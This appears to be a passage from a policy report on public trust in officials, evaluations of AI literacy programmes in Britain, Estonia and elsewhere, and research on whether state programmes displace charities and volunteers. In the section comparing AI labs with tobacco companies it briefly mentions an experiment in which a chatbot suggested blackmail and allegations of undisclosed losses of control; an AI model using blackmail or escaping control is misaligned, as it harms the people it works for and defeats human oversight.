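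On 22 May newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven from London to Durham, in the north of England, during the lockdown, when the government had told people to stay at home. The prime minister defended him. Confidence in the government fell within days among people in England, while people in Scotland and Wales, who were rating their own devolved governments, showed no comparable fall. Because the three countries faced the same virus, the difference is fairly strong evidence that the scandal caused the fall. It is not conclusive, because England was also relaxing its restrictions in a different way and the participants were volunteers rather than a random sample.

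Scotland had already had a similar scandal, in which its chief medical officer resigned in early April after visiting her second home twice. Her resignation may have helped the Scottish government keep people's confidence, but the survey cannot show whether it did.

During the pandemic, the government at first kept the membership of its scientific advisory group secret. In May 2020 a group of scientists set up a rival panel, Independent SAGE, which met in public. At about the same time, the government published most of its own advisers' names. Citizens could then compare the two panels, though some members of Independent SAGE were also campaigning for particular policies.

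It is harder to tell what has damaged trust over longer periods. IPS Journal reports that the share of Americans who considered vaccination extremely important fell from 64 per cent in 2001 to 40 per cent in 2024, and attributes the fall to a loss of trust in institutions. But the figures measure how important people think vaccination is, not their trust in institutions, and the fall may also be because people care less about diseases they no longer see.

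### When officials kept trust

Inquiries are a biased sample of official reassurances. Suppose officials reassure the public about 100 risks and are right about 95. If Parliament orders inquiries into four of the five failures and none of the successes, someone who reads every inquiry report will see only failures, even though officials were right 95 per cent of the time.

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose the messages before anyone knows the outcome. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested messages about Covid-19 vaccines on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague reassurance, while others read specific facts that were either favourable or unfavourable to the vaccine.

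In an experiment on vaccine communication, unfavourable facts made people less willing to be vaccinated but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories. A government that wants people to adopt AI would face the same choice, since giving bad news could raise trust but make people less willing to use AI. The vaccines were hypothetical and the researchers measured trust straight afterwards, so the gain in trust might not last through a real campaign.

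The Cumbrian interviews support the same conclusion. A farmers' union representative told Wynne that when a scientist says he doesn't know, "perhaps there's hope for the future".

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The closest resemblance to AI is in the role of governments. Many now promote AI while judging its risks, as British ministers did with beef. The science of AI risk is also uncertain, as the science of beef safety was in 1989, and a minister could just as easily quote an expert body's reassuring conclusion and leave out its caveat.

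AI labs are less like the tobacco companies, because several labs say that AI could be catastrophic, whereas no tobacco company in 1954 told the public that its product might kill its customers. Lessons about false reassurance cannot simply be used in reverse to discredit warnings, but they do apply when a lab reassures people, as OpenAI did about the public version of ChatGPT after the attack on Hugging Face.

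AI labs, like the tobacco companies, pay for research into the dangers of their own products, and the public can ask whether they publish results that hurt them. Anthropic published the experiment in which its chatbot suggested blackmail, a result a tobacco company would probably have withheld. If California's allegations are right, OpenAI disclosed only some of its losses of control. Nobody outside the labs knows what they have withheld entirely, and it took lawsuits and leaks to find out what the tobacco companies had withheld.

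Experts also have no settled view on AI catastrophe that a company could deny. By the 1960s, demands for more research into smoking were mostly a delaying tactic, but the same demand about advanced AI may be sincere, since experts have not agreed how to measure the danger. Even a strong consensus may not settle public opinion. IPS Journal notes that roughly 88 per cent of scientists in one survey considered genetically modified food safe, yet the share of Americans who agreed fell from 37 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent in 2020.

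The farmers Wynne studied could correct the scientists because they knew about sheep, grass and fences. Nurses, teachers and benefit claimants have similar knowledge of how an AI system works where they use it, and officials could easily make the same mistake of not asking them. Nobody has that kind of everyday experience of AI systems that escape human control, so citizens depend much more on experts to judge that risk, and therefore on whether anyone independent can see the evidence.

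## Evaluations of AI education and public engagement programmes

Citizens who learn more about AI can depend less on experts, and governments and companies now offer programmes to teach them. The table compares four of these programmes.

| Programme | Who pays | Who writes the material | Who teaches | Results so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Skills Boost, UK | Companies pay for the courses, the government for the website | Mostly large technology companies | The companies, online | Registrations and completed courses |
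| Demystifying AI, UK | UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder | 15 science centres and museums | The centres' staff, with visiting researchers | Attendance and questionnaires on the day |
| Let's Talk AI, UK | A state research council | University researchers, from residents' questions | Nobody (it uses comics at bus stops and online) | None announced at the launch |
| AI Leap, Estonia | The state and private sponsors | OpenAI supplies the chatbot | School teachers | Number of users; a study of learning is under way |

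None of the results in the last column compares participants with similar people who did not take part.

### Ten million workers

In June 2025 the British government and 11 companies promised to train 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030. In January 2026 ministers raised the target to 10 million, nearly a third of the workforce. Any adult can now take free introductory courses, known as AI Skills Boost, on the AI Skills Hub website. Some take less than 20 minutes, and people who complete selected courses earn a virtual badge.

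Ministers gave mostly economic reasons for expanding free AI training in the UK government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*. Only 21 per cent of workers feel confident using AI at work, and one in six businesses used it in mid-2025. Ministers want Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, which they think could add up to £140 billion a year to output. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary at the time, also said training would put "power and control" into people's hands.

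The scheme is also cheap. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a copy of a ministerial answer to the House of Lords, gives the value of the government's contract for the Hub as £4 million. Another minister said in an answer on Parallel Parliament that the companies deliver their courses "at no cost to government". If the scheme reached all 10 million workers, the contract so far would have cost 40p per worker.

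The companies that pay the rest of the cost also decide most of what people learn. Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'*, object that all 14 foundation courses come from large American organisations, which train people on their own platforms. They found little sign that the courses cover people's rights, how to negotiate over the use of AI, or whether to use it at all. They also object that the money bypasses local groups that have taught these topics for years.

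These critics could both gain if the government changed its mind, since Tania Duarte founded We and AI, a non-profit that teaches AI literacy, and Susan Oman leads Let's Talk AI. But anyone can check who wrote the courses, and the word "American" is only slightly too strong. *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026) lists Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the authors, and Accenture has its headquarters in Dublin.

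Companies that sell AI assistants have an interest in recommending them, so by Krishna and Morgan's reasoning, a course by a trade union or an advice charity would add more to the Hub than another course by a software company.

The government had partly answered Carmi and colleagues' criticism before they published it. Some of them had signed a letter in July 2025 asking for independent teaching material. In January 2026 a minister said in an answer published on Parallel Parliament that the training would cover responsible and ethical use. Skills England, the state skills agency, checked the courses against a benchmark that includes understanding the risks. But a course could meet that benchmark by teaching people to check a chatbot's answers, without telling them what to do if their employer uses AI to rank them.

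In June 2026, ministers announced a partnership with trade unions meant to give workers a say in how employers introduce AI, according to *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* from DSIT, then the technology ministry. This is closer to what the critics wanted, although it is separate from the courses.

The government has also funded some local groups through an £11.9 million digital inclusion fund, which supported 85 community-led projects in England. Age UK Westminster used its share to teach older people about AI, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. But the fund was due to close on 31 March 2026, two months after ministers expanded the Hub. In November the government gave four training projects in Barnsley a total of more than £800,000. Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) describes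 the training as practical skills for the workplace, so these projects don't fill the gap critics complain about.

Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, analysed more than 590 courses on the Hub and found that about 60 per cent charged a fee. Only four of the 137 courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon did. On those figures, the three companies supplied more than half of the free courses, so learners who cannot pay depend heavily on them.

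### Counting courses and counting people

By January 2026, people had completed 1,001,147 courses, according to the UK government's *AI Skills Boost*. The partner companies supplied this figure, which covers every AI course they had delivered since June 2025, from beginners' lessons to machine-learning engineering. Patel reports that it also includes courses taken by the companies' own staff, so it can include training the companies would have run anyway. The figure counts courses rather than people, and if learners took three courses each on average, a million completions would mean about 330,000 people.

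Ministers have nevertheless presented the courses as progress towards training 10 million people. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, did so in his foreword to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026).

The number of people registered on the Hub is much lower. PwC UK, the consultancy that designed the Hub with the state innovation agency, reported just over 2,000 registrations in the Hub's first seven months. After the January publicity, the number rose to 55,952 by 19 March and 65,965 by 24 April, or about 0.7 per cent of the target. The two counts measure different things, because some people register and never finish a course, while others learn on a company's own site without registering.

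An MP asked in May how the department tracked individual learners. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave the figures for April registrations and the million courses but did not explain how learners were tracked. Enterprise Nation, a small-business network in the programme, says completions had reached 1.7 million by April. Patel reports that officials refused to break down the January total by company or course because the data was commercially sensitive.

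The government has published unreliable figures of this kind before. In 2020 the education department spent more than £1 million on a website of free online courses called the skills toolkits. The department counted web hits as registrations, and counted some people as having completed a course after they had looked at a page for three minutes. The statistics regulator raised concerns and the department stopped publishing the data.

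Ministers plan to assess the Hub's value for money by tracking its use, surveying learners about their skills and employability, and measuring productivity and AI adoption. A worker who learns on a course that a tool is unreliable and persuades her employer not to buy it has used her training well, but she would count against the programme on the adoption measure. The peer who asked about value for money also asked how many people had finished a course and how many users were digitally excluded, but the answer gave neither figure.

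Skills England's research into what works has a similar emphasis. FE News' *New tools will help Employers Maximise AI Productivity Gains* describes a study by Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London, which drew on more than 150 employers. Employers are more likely to know whether training helped their business than whether it made their staff better at challenging them.

### What 70,000 visitors learned

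The Association for Science and Discovery Centres (ASDC) ran Demystifying AI, a non-commercial programme funded by UK Research and Innovation, at 15 centres across the UK from January to April 2026. Visitors tried to tell real images from artificial ones, met researchers and, in Bristol, explored a textile map showing hidden uses of AI around the city. People from the AI industry were also involved, and ASDC's *Demystifying AI* thanks a Google DeepMind employee among its expert advisers.

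*Demystifying AI* (Cunningham, 2026), the external evaluation, reports 70,021 participants, including 44,011 children and 1,659 livestream views. The average stay at an activity was 25 minutes.

ASDC says that 65 per cent felt more able to evaluate AI critically afterwards. The figure is based on 633 answers from five of the centres, fewer than one for every 100 participants. The questionnaire statement was "I felt able to question and be critical about AI", and someone who was already sceptical could truthfully agree with it without having changed. The answers suggest that most respondents felt free to ask awkward questions, which is to the centres' credit, but they do not show that anybody's judgement had improved.

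The best-known result is a fall in negative perceptions from 32 to 10 per cent. Three centres asked visitors, before and after, to rate the statement "I can see how AI is used for the public benefit" or a similar one about their family and community. ASDC counts disagreement as a negative perception. The centres collected 1,901 answers beforehand but only 746 afterwards. There was no control group and no follow-up weeks later.

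The missing answers could account for some of the fall, since the people who left without answering may have been the least impressed. If those who disagreed at the start were half as likely as everyone else to fill in the second questionnaire, the share who disagreed would have dropped from 32 to 19 per cent without anyone changing their mind. To explain the whole fall, they would have to have been only a quarter as likely, which is hard to believe. The events therefore probably changed some minds, at least for the afternoon.

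The centres mostly showed people helpful uses of AI and then asked whether they could see how it helped. They offered no matching statement about how AI might harm a visitor's community, so someone who had learned a lot about both benefits and harms would have given the same answer as someone who had heard only about benefits. A change of mind can still be a sign of learning. One visitor said "I was thinking about Terminator but I can see how it's helping science", and anyone who discovers that doctors use AI to detect disease has learned a fact.

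The organisers' intended outcomes included both critical thinking and seeing AI as a public benefit. In ASDC's *Over 70,000 people explore artificial intelligence through national 'Demystifying AI' programme* (2026), a manager at the state funding council that oversaw the project links such events to the wish of government and business to encourage adoption of AI. An organiser writing in ASDC's *What's the secret to more meaningful conversations about AI?* recommends less abstract debate and more "relevance, usefulness and real-world impact". Following this advice would make an event more engaging but leave visitors less time to talk about who controls AI.

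Some of the centres' staff noticed the problem. One centre decided that its first talk had been too positive, and then spent more time on the audience's worries. A member of staff thought visitors needed to know in advance that the show was "not just propaganda".

Some college-age visitors swore off AI after hearing how much water and energy it uses. Cunningham lists this under unexpected outcomes and quotes a comment that it "wasn't a goal". If the figures were fair and the visitors understood them, the programme informed these people just as well as it informed those who went home enthusiastic.

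An evaluator could separate learning from persuasion by asking visitors, before and after their visit, whether they approve of two uses of AI, one that works well and one with a record of failure. Suppose half approve of each beforehand. Approval might rise to 65 per cent for the good use and fall to 30 per cent for the bad one if visitors learn to tell them apart, but rise to 65 per cent for both if they only become friendlier to AI. Staff saw hints that visitors were distinguishing between uses, because they disagreed about CCTV but warmed to AI in neighbourhood planning and food-sharing schemes.

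The programme may have done most for the centres. Many of their staff initially doubted they could answer questions about AI, and some were hostile to AI. By the end, most centres said that staff confidence would be a lasting gain, and several had exhibits they could reuse. These gains would be the opposite of displacement, but the evidence comes from a questionnaire at the end of the grant, when at least one centre was hoping for more funding.

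### Comics at bus stops

For the Sheffield campaign, Oman's team spent six months on research and community workshops, asking residents about their fears and questions. The team then worked with an illustrator to turn the answers into webtoons, which are comics that people scroll through on a phone. The first three cover AI in the media, in everyday life and in schools. Margaret Colling, a retired librarian from Morecambe who had once sat on a people's panel on AI, suggested putting them on bus stops.

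The University of Sheffield calls this Britain's first community-designed AI awareness campaign. Residents' answers changed its content, though people who see it while waiting for a bus are only being informed. The campaign is funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is part of UK Research and Innovation. UK Research and Innovation therefore indirectly funded both this campaign and Demystifying AI, and ministers did not write either of them.

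The university's announcement gives no results from the pilot, which covers three places. Comics that answer people's own questions are more likely to interest them than a lesson on writing prompts, but commuters might enjoy the comics without learning anything. Researchers could test this by asking people the same few questions at bus stops in the three pilot places and in three similar places without the comics. Oman and Colling already want the government to take the campaign nationwide, but it would be sensible to run this test first.

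### When a company supplies the classroom

Estonia's AI Leap puts a commercial chatbot into schools across the country. OpenAI (2026) says its ChatGPT Edu reaches more than 20,000 Estonian students and 4,600 teachers. The company is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford University to study how AI affects the students' learning, and has promised to publish the findings. If the study includes a fair comparison group, it could be the most informative evaluation of any of these programmes. However, OpenAI has a large stake in the result, since it supplies both the chatbot and the set of measures that its education partnerships use.

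Estonia is one of eight members of the first group in OpenAI's Education for Countries, which also includes Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore joined in May 2026. The company reports "concrete signals of positive impact" from several of them:

- In Kazakhstan, 84,000 educators completed training, and nine in ten of those surveyed found ChatGPT Edu useful for work.
- In Slovakia, more than nine in ten university educators surveyed reported higher productivity, and said they saved about five hours a week.
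- In Jordan, more than a million students have "engaged" with an AI assistant.
- In Greece, OpenAI's accelerator picked 21 start-ups from 240 applicants.

None of these results measures what pupils learned. The five hours may also be an overestimate, as the programmers' estimates were in METR's trial. The Greek result is about business, although OpenAI lists it as progress in an education programme.

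Experience AI, which the Raspberry Pi Foundation created with Google DeepMind, gives teachers lessons about AI, not just an AI tool. *Experience AI* (Raspberry Pi Foundation, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of educators say the training increased their knowledge, and 87 per cent of students say they better understand AI's benefits and risks. Both figures are self-assessments, and a short test before and after would be better evidence. The foundation says it has trained 30,000 educators who "can reach" about 2.9 million young people, or nearly 100 each. The 2.9 million is an estimate of how many they could teach, not a count of pupils who had a lesson.

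Companies including Google, Apple, Intel and Oracle have signed the Trump administration's pledge on AI education. *AI Literacy Initiatives and the Circulation of Power*, a commentary, applies the literacy scholar Deborah Brandt's idea of "literacy sponsors", those who help people learn to read and write and who benefit from doing so. Sponsors influence who gets taught and for what purpose. The commentary's most striking example is Alpha School, a company that signed the pledge and sells a one-week summer programme in the Hamptons for $4,500. The public can learn little from a promise to invest in education unless somebody checks which pupils benefit, though one expensive course doesn't show that the pledge is worthless.

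Companies have also had some influence on the definition of AI literacy. The OECD and the European Commission have drafted a framework for schools with input from TeachAI, whose advisory committee includes Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The OECD plans to test 15-year-olds on media and AI literacy in 2029, as part of its international PISA tests. Couture, Martini and Robertson (2025), in *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push*, fear that this will turn schools into a testing ground for AI. They also point out that the framework mentions AI 442 times and teachers 10 times, though this is weak evidence because any framework for AI literacy will mention AI a lot. The test will probably affect teaching, since schools tend to teach what an international league table measures. If it asks pupils to challenge an automated decision, it could do more for civic capacity than any of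 the company courses.

Finland has taught AI widely without relying on a chatbot company. The University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish software consultancy, launched the free online course Elements of AI in 2018. Learners have to do exercises to earn the certificate, so a certificate is better evidence of learning than a registration.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply or use AI systems to make sure their staff know enough about them. For the 2026 amendments, the European Commission proposed ending this obligation and having governments encourage the training instead. Both versions are about staff, so a bank clerk might learn when to doubt the software that scores loan applications, but the applicant would not.

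### What hardly anyone measured

Most of these programmes count people who attended, registered or finished a course, and some ask how they felt afterwards. Evaluators have hardly ever measured the things that would reveal whether citizens became more able to act for themselves:

- **Local groups' money.** The British government can say how many community-led projects its digital inclusion fund supported. Nobody seems to have checked how many kept going after the fund closed, or whether donors gave less because the state was paying.
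- **Staff and volunteers.** Cunningham records 1,429 hours that researchers and industry professionals gave to Demystifying AI. She doesn't record whether the 82 community groups that took part gained or lost volunteers of their own.
- **Refusal.** Only two of the 15 centres asked visitors whether they felt able to decide when to use AI and when not to, and they collected 93 answers.
- **Later civic action.** A teacher reported that her pupils went on to debate the use of AI in war, which is a good sign from one class. No evaluator followed participants to see whether they joined a group, replied to a consultation or contested an automated decision.
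- **People who stayed away.** The surveys cover people who came to a science centre or signed up for a course, and those who already distrust the organisers may have done neither.

ASDC's centres could have run a better evaluation at little cost by inviting half of the 82 community groups, chosen at random, in the first four months and the rest afterwards. In April they could have telephoned all 82 to ask how many volunteers each had, how many hours the volunteers gave and whether the group had raised a question about AI with its council or school. With 41 groups in each half, they would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Including the 294 schools in the same way would have let them detect a much smaller difference.

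## Whether state programmes displace civic groups: evidence from other fields

Evaluators of AI programmes have hardly ever measured displacement, so the closest evidence comes from fields where governments have long paid for things that citizens also provide. Economists there have measured displacement rates from slightly below zero to 0.72, a rate at which people withdraw 72 cents for every dollar the state adds.

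### Grants and donations

*Government support and charitable donations* (2017), by Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers, combined earlier research on giving. In about two-thirds of the estimates, donations were lower when government support was higher, and in the other third they were higher. In laboratory experiments, people gave 64 cents less for each extra dollar of government support. In studies of real giving, donations were on average 6 cents higher for each extra dollar.

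That second average includes some cases of heavy displacement. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne used records from more than 8,000 charities and found that about 72 per cent of a grant's value was lost in private giving. Donors caused little of the loss, and 70 per cent or more of it, depending on which charities the researchers included, came from charities cutting their own fundraising.

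The British evidence is more encouraging. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a 2023 review by Julia Bredtmann and Fernanda Martínez Flores, describes a study of 5,000 charities that applied for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. The researchers compared changes in income between charities that won a grant and those that did not. The grants displaced no other income, and medium-sized charities gained a little from other sources.

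| Evidence | Donations lost per extra dollar | What the charity gains from a $1,000 grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Andreoni and Payne's charities | 72 cents | $280 |
| Laboratory experiments | 64 cents | $360 |
| British lottery applicants | None | About $1,000 |
| Studies of real giving, on average | Minus 6 cents | $1,060 |

The lottery study's comparison is fairer than most because every charity in it wanted a grant. But lottery money does not come out of general taxation, so donors had less reason to feel they had already paid through their taxes.

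Publicity for state programmes may also discourage private contributions. According to the same review, private giving to education fell by 8 per cent in American states that spent lottery revenue on schools, partly because some of those states advertised what the lottery was paying for. A ministry that announces it is training 10 million people might similarly persuade volunteers that they are not needed.

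A finding of no displacement is not conclusive. *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?*, a survey of the research, reports that most older studies found no measurable displacement, and that economists began to find it once they had better data and methods.

### Why laboratory figures are higher

In a typical experiment, researchers give participants some money and ask how much they will pass on. In one such experiment, the giver started with $18 and the recipient with $2. In a second version, they started with $15 and $5, as if a government had already moved $3 from the giver to the recipient. A giver who cared only about how much the recipient ended up with, and who would have given at least $3 in the first version, should give $3 less in the second. Participants gave less, but the drop was smaller than $3.

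Another experiment isolated the pleasure of giving. The researchers reduced their own payment to a charity by a dollar for each dollar a participant gave, so the charity received the same amount whatever the participant did. Participants still gave about a fifth of their $10.

De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking note in *Crowding-out or crowding-in* that laboratory participants belong to a small group and have just watched the experimenter "tax" them, whereas real donors know very little about what a charity gets from the government. According to IZA World of Labor, displacement in experiments was small when participants could not easily tell where the outside money came from, and complete when researchers told them it came from a tax on their own money.

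The average from studies of real giving may understate displacement. A charity with a good reputation may attract both donors and officials, so it can look as if the grants brought in the donations. The laboratory figure, by contrast, is probably too high for a national programme that few volunteers have heard of. A village is more like the laboratory. If the council starts a free AI class in the hall where volunteers already run one, everybody will know about it and the volunteers may well stop running theirs.

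Economists also disagree about whether small or large programmes displace more. In one experiment, participants could add to a foundation's gift of books for a child whose house had burned down. When the foundation was giving little, participants reduced their own gifts by the full amount of any increase in the foundation's gift, but this effect weakened as the foundation gave more. Hackl, Halla and Pruckner (2009), in *Volunteering and the State*, cite research on actual donations in which modest public support attracted private money and larger amounts displaced it. Governments therefore cannot yet assume that starting small will limit displacement.

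A charity's age may be a better guide. Heutel found that the link between government grants and higher donations was strongest among young charities, which the public knows least about. De Wit and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that donors see a grant as a sign of quality. Most groups that work on AI are new, so a grant might help them more than it would an established charity.

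These studies examined charities that already existed, but in many towns nobody has yet started a group on AI. A state programme in those towns could displace only groups that someone would otherwise have founded, and that loss would not appear in charity accounts.

### Volunteering in large and small welfare states

Critics of the welfare state have long argued that it weakens the ties between citizens by taking over their duties to one another. Van Oorschot and Arts (2005), in *The social capital of European welfare states*, tested this with surveys from 23 countries in 1999 and 2000. They used eight measures of social capital (people's networks, trust and shared norms), including active work in voluntary organisations.

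Countries that spent more on welfare tended to have more active volunteers. The correlation was 0.56, but adjusting for national wealth reduced it to 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant. The sample of 23 countries was too small to separate the effects of wealth and welfare spending very well.

Van Oorschot and Arts then compared individuals. People in high-spending countries belonged to more associations and trusted institutions more. The only clear sign of displacement was in what they call trustworthiness, because people in high-spending countries were more willing to excuse benefit fraud, tax evasion, bribery and lying. Political engagement was also a little lower where spending was higher, although Scandinavians were more engaged than the British and Irish. A programme could therefore leave volunteering intact but reduce people's interest in politics, which matters more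 for questioning authorities.

Even so, governments seem to have limited influence on who volunteers. All the national characteristics together, including wealth, religion and inequality, explained about 3 per cent of the differences in active participation between individuals.

Hackl and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using the same survey question on volunteering. They combined answers from almost 38,000 people in 24 rich countries between 1981 and 2000, and found that people became less likely to volunteer as their country's social spending rose.

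Both findings can be right because one compares different countries and the other compares the same countries over time. Suppose 50 per cent of people volunteer in a country that spends 30 per cent of its income on welfare, and 15 per cent volunteer in one that spends 20 per cent. Comparing the two would suggest that welfare encourages volunteering, but the first country may have had strong associations for a century. If its volunteering falls to 47 per cent when spending rises to 32 per cent, comparing it with its own past shows displacement that the comparison between countries hid. Hackl and colleagues compared countries over time, which is better for predicting what a new programme would do. This comparison can still mislead, because a recession can raise welfare spending and leave people with less energy for volunteering at the same time.

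Citizens may also influence the state. Lo Prete and Sacchi (2023), in *Civic engagement and government spending*, estimate that governments spend more because citizens take part in associations. To separate cause from effect, they used differences in how countries respond to global warming, a method that depends on several assumptions. But the idea is plausible, since associations often campaign for public services.

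Later research suggests that the design of welfare matters more than its size. *The welfare state and social capital in Europe* (2017) found that social capital was higher where benefits were generous and somewhat lower where the welfare state was large, but the link with generosity was much stronger. In the 2017–18 round of the European Values Study, people were also more likely to volunteer in countries with generous benefits, and the gap in volunteering between countries with generous and meagre pensions was greatest among retired people. Presumably people with decent pensions don't need part-time jobs and so have more time to volunteer.

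This explanation doesn't transfer easily to AI education, because a 20-minute course on writing prompts takes up a little of people's time instead of freeing it as a pension does. A closer equivalent would be paid leave for employees who want to help their union examine a new AI system.

Donors may also switch causes when the state takes over one of them. ERNOP (2026), a European network of researchers on philanthropy, summarises a comparison of 19 countries that found no relation between public spending and the amount people gave, though donors sometimes gave to fields other than those the government supported. IZA World of Labor presents what appears to be the same comparison as evidence that public spending attracts donations. If donors do switch causes, publicly funded teaching on how to use AI could free charities to contest automated decisions.

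### Fire engines and neighbourhood disaster groups

Volunteers sometimes need state support before they can begin. Hackl and colleagues note that people will volunteer for a fire brigade only if somebody has bought the fire engine. In Austria, only the six largest cities have professional fire brigades, and volunteers protect at least 70 per cent of the population. Ostrom's argument for co-production applies here, because the engine and the crew are each of little use without the other. For AI, the equivalent of the fire engine might be a legal right to see how a council's software works, which volunteers cannot grant themselves.

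Japan's voluntary disaster prevention organisations need less equipment. Inagi City's *About Self-Defense Organizations* says local people form these groups voluntarily, on the principle that "we protect our own community ourselves." The city cites past earthquakes in which neighbours saved many lives in the first hours.

The state is still heavily involved. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) writes guidelines to "foster" the groups, and expects them to put out fires, rescue and treat the injured, and guide evacuations. None of those tasks involves asking whether the city was right to allow houses on a flood plain. A group could therefore be excellent at rescue but have no practice in criticising the officials who support it.

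For *Examination of Continuation Factors of Regional Disaster Prevention Activities*, Hinoda and Takenouchi (2026) interviewed nine members of a disaster prevention committee about why they stayed involved. Members had come to find the work meaningful, and they could speak freely and try things that might fail. The local government's involvement also influenced participation. Nine interviews cannot show how often state programmes displace civic groups, and people who had already left the committee might have described the local government's role less favourably.

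Municipal counts of Japan's disaster organisations and their yearly activities from 2014 to 2023 would allow a better test. Researchers could compare towns before and after the local government increased its support, and see whether activities the town did not fund also increased.

### Psychological defence and media literacy

Sweden, Finland and Taiwan have each tried to prepare the public for disinformation or crisis, but they have divided the work between the state and citizens differently. In Sweden the state leads this work. It set up a Psychological Defence Agency in 2022 to counter foreign disinformation, and in 2018 and 2024 another agency sent every household a booklet on preparing for crisis or war. A booklet can reach people who don't belong to any association, but it doesn't create associations for them to join.

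Finland has a state institute that promotes media education, but schools, libraries and associations do much of the teaching, some of them with government grants. The associations have their own staff and members, so they could continue in some form if a minister lost interest. But they also have to apply to the state for part of their income, which gives them a reason to be tactful.

Volunteer programmers founded g0v, Taiwan's best-known civic technology community, in 2012. Their first project presented the government's budget in a form that people could understand and question. Some members later worked with the government, and one, Audrey Tang, became a minister. A group that began by scrutinising the state would lose its identity if it stopped, which may protect its independence better than any clause in a grant agreement. But a group whose leading members join the government may find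 it harder to criticise their work.

Some long-run evidence suggests that an active state need not weaken a country's voluntary associations. Van Oorschot and Arts cite historical research in which Swedes' trust in others, political engagement and voluntary activity all grew as their welfare state expanded. Similar research found no decline in social capital in Finland. These trends cover welfare as a whole and end before 2002, so they cannot show how the newer programmes affected any particular group. Rising wealth and education may also explain the trends, since both countries became richer and better educated over the same period, and richer, better-educated people volunteer more.

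### When the state cuts back

If state provision displaces citizens' activity, cutting that provision should bring some of that activity back. Britain's coalition government relied on this idea in 2010 when it promoted the "Big Society", in which volunteers would take on more of the work of public services. *Public Spending and Volunteering* (Bartels, Cozzi and Mantovan, 2011) traced the plan to a widespread belief that public spending crowds out volunteering, and argued that the belief lacked support.

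De Wit and colleagues report that charities in the United States and Canada raised more money themselves when government support fell. In Germany, however, cuts started what researchers call a starvation cycle. Funders like to see low overheads, so a charity that has lost a grant saves on administration and fundraising staff, and then finds it harder to raise money to replace the grant.

Suppose a group gets $50,000 a year from the state and $20,000 from donors, and spends $10,000 on a part-time fundraiser. When the grant ends, the North American response is to keep the fundraiser and try to double the donations. If the group dismisses her to pay the rent, it may also lose half the donations and be left with $10,000 a year. Whether it can afford to keep her probably depends on its savings and how much notice it gets.

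Individuals may respond differently from organisations. In *Government retrenchment and citizen participation in volunteering*, Suzuki compared rich countries by average yearly change in government spending over ten years and found that participation was higher where governments had cut back. More people may volunteer at food banks because more people are hungry, even while the charities that run them get poorer. A rise in volunteering after a cut is therefore not always good news, and doesn't show that volunteers have replaced what the state used to do. Bredtmann and Martínez Flores conclude that governments cannot count on private giving to make up for cuts either.

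### Conditions for strengthening civic groups

The evidence suggests several conditions under which state support is more likely to strengthen citizens' own activity than to displace it, though only the first two have good evidence behind them.

| Condition | Main evidence | How well supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The group keeps raising money and recruiting after it wins a grant | Lost fundraising explained most of the displacement among 8,000 charities | Well supported for donations, weakly for volunteers |
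| People do not conclude that the state has already done the job | Experiments that hid or revealed a tax, and publicity for American lotteries | Well supported for donations, weakly for volunteers |
| The state funds organisations instead of providing the service itself | *Government support and charitable donations*, from a comparison of many studies | Weakly supported, because the studies differ in other ways |
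| The state supplies what volunteers lack | Fire brigades | Weakly supported, because it rests on examples |
| Citizens have the time and income to take part | *The welfare state and social capital in Europe* and later surveys | Weakly supported, because countries differ in other ways |
| Funding ends with enough notice for the group to replace it | German and North American charities | Weakly supported, because the countries point in different directions |
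| The group can criticise its funder without losing money | Reasoning about incentives | Weakly supported |

The first condition is the easiest to write into a grant. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new private donations. A group that teaches people about AI could match it with volunteer hours instead. A strict rule would favour groups in prosperous areas, where donors and volunteers are easier to find, so a fair scheme would require a smaller match in poorer towns.

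On the third condition, De Wit and Bekkers found that studies of grants to organisations were less likely to find displacement of donations than studies of direct government spending. This goes against a common worry that such grants are especially likely to displace donations. One possible reason is that a charity with a grant can still ask for donations, while officials who run a service themselves do not ask anyone for help.

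Research on volunteers offers indirect evidence about criticism of government. Hackl and colleagues found that people whose politics matched the government's were less likely to volunteer, perhaps because they trusted it to act for them. If so, civic groups rely partly on people who disagree with ministers. A government that funded only groups it found agreeable would then be paying the people with the least need for a group, and might lose those who would have asked it awkward questions.

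### Britain's choice between central and local delivery

The British government faces this choice in its media literacy policy, which covers AI. DSIT's *A Safe, Informed Digital Nation* (2026) sets out 27 actions for the next three years. The central ones include an advice campaign for parents, an online safety hub and a revised national curriculum, which schools will start teaching in September 2028. Five of the 27 are in the section on local initiatives.

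The plan does contain safeguards against displacement. Ministers promise not to duplicate others' work and describe community organisations as essential partners in reaching adults. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is working with libraries and community organisations in places such as Birmingham and Greater Manchester, and wants to build media literacy into existing services instead of funding one-off projects. This approach fits the evidence that the state does better when it adds to what local people already have.

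The plan's funding is less reassuring. The plan relies partly on the digital inclusion fund, which was due to close in the month the plan was published. Another fund offers up to £5 million over the following year for work on community cohesion, which "could include" media literacy. Unlike schools, which can plan for a curriculum that starts in two years, local groups can't plan around a fund that is about to close.

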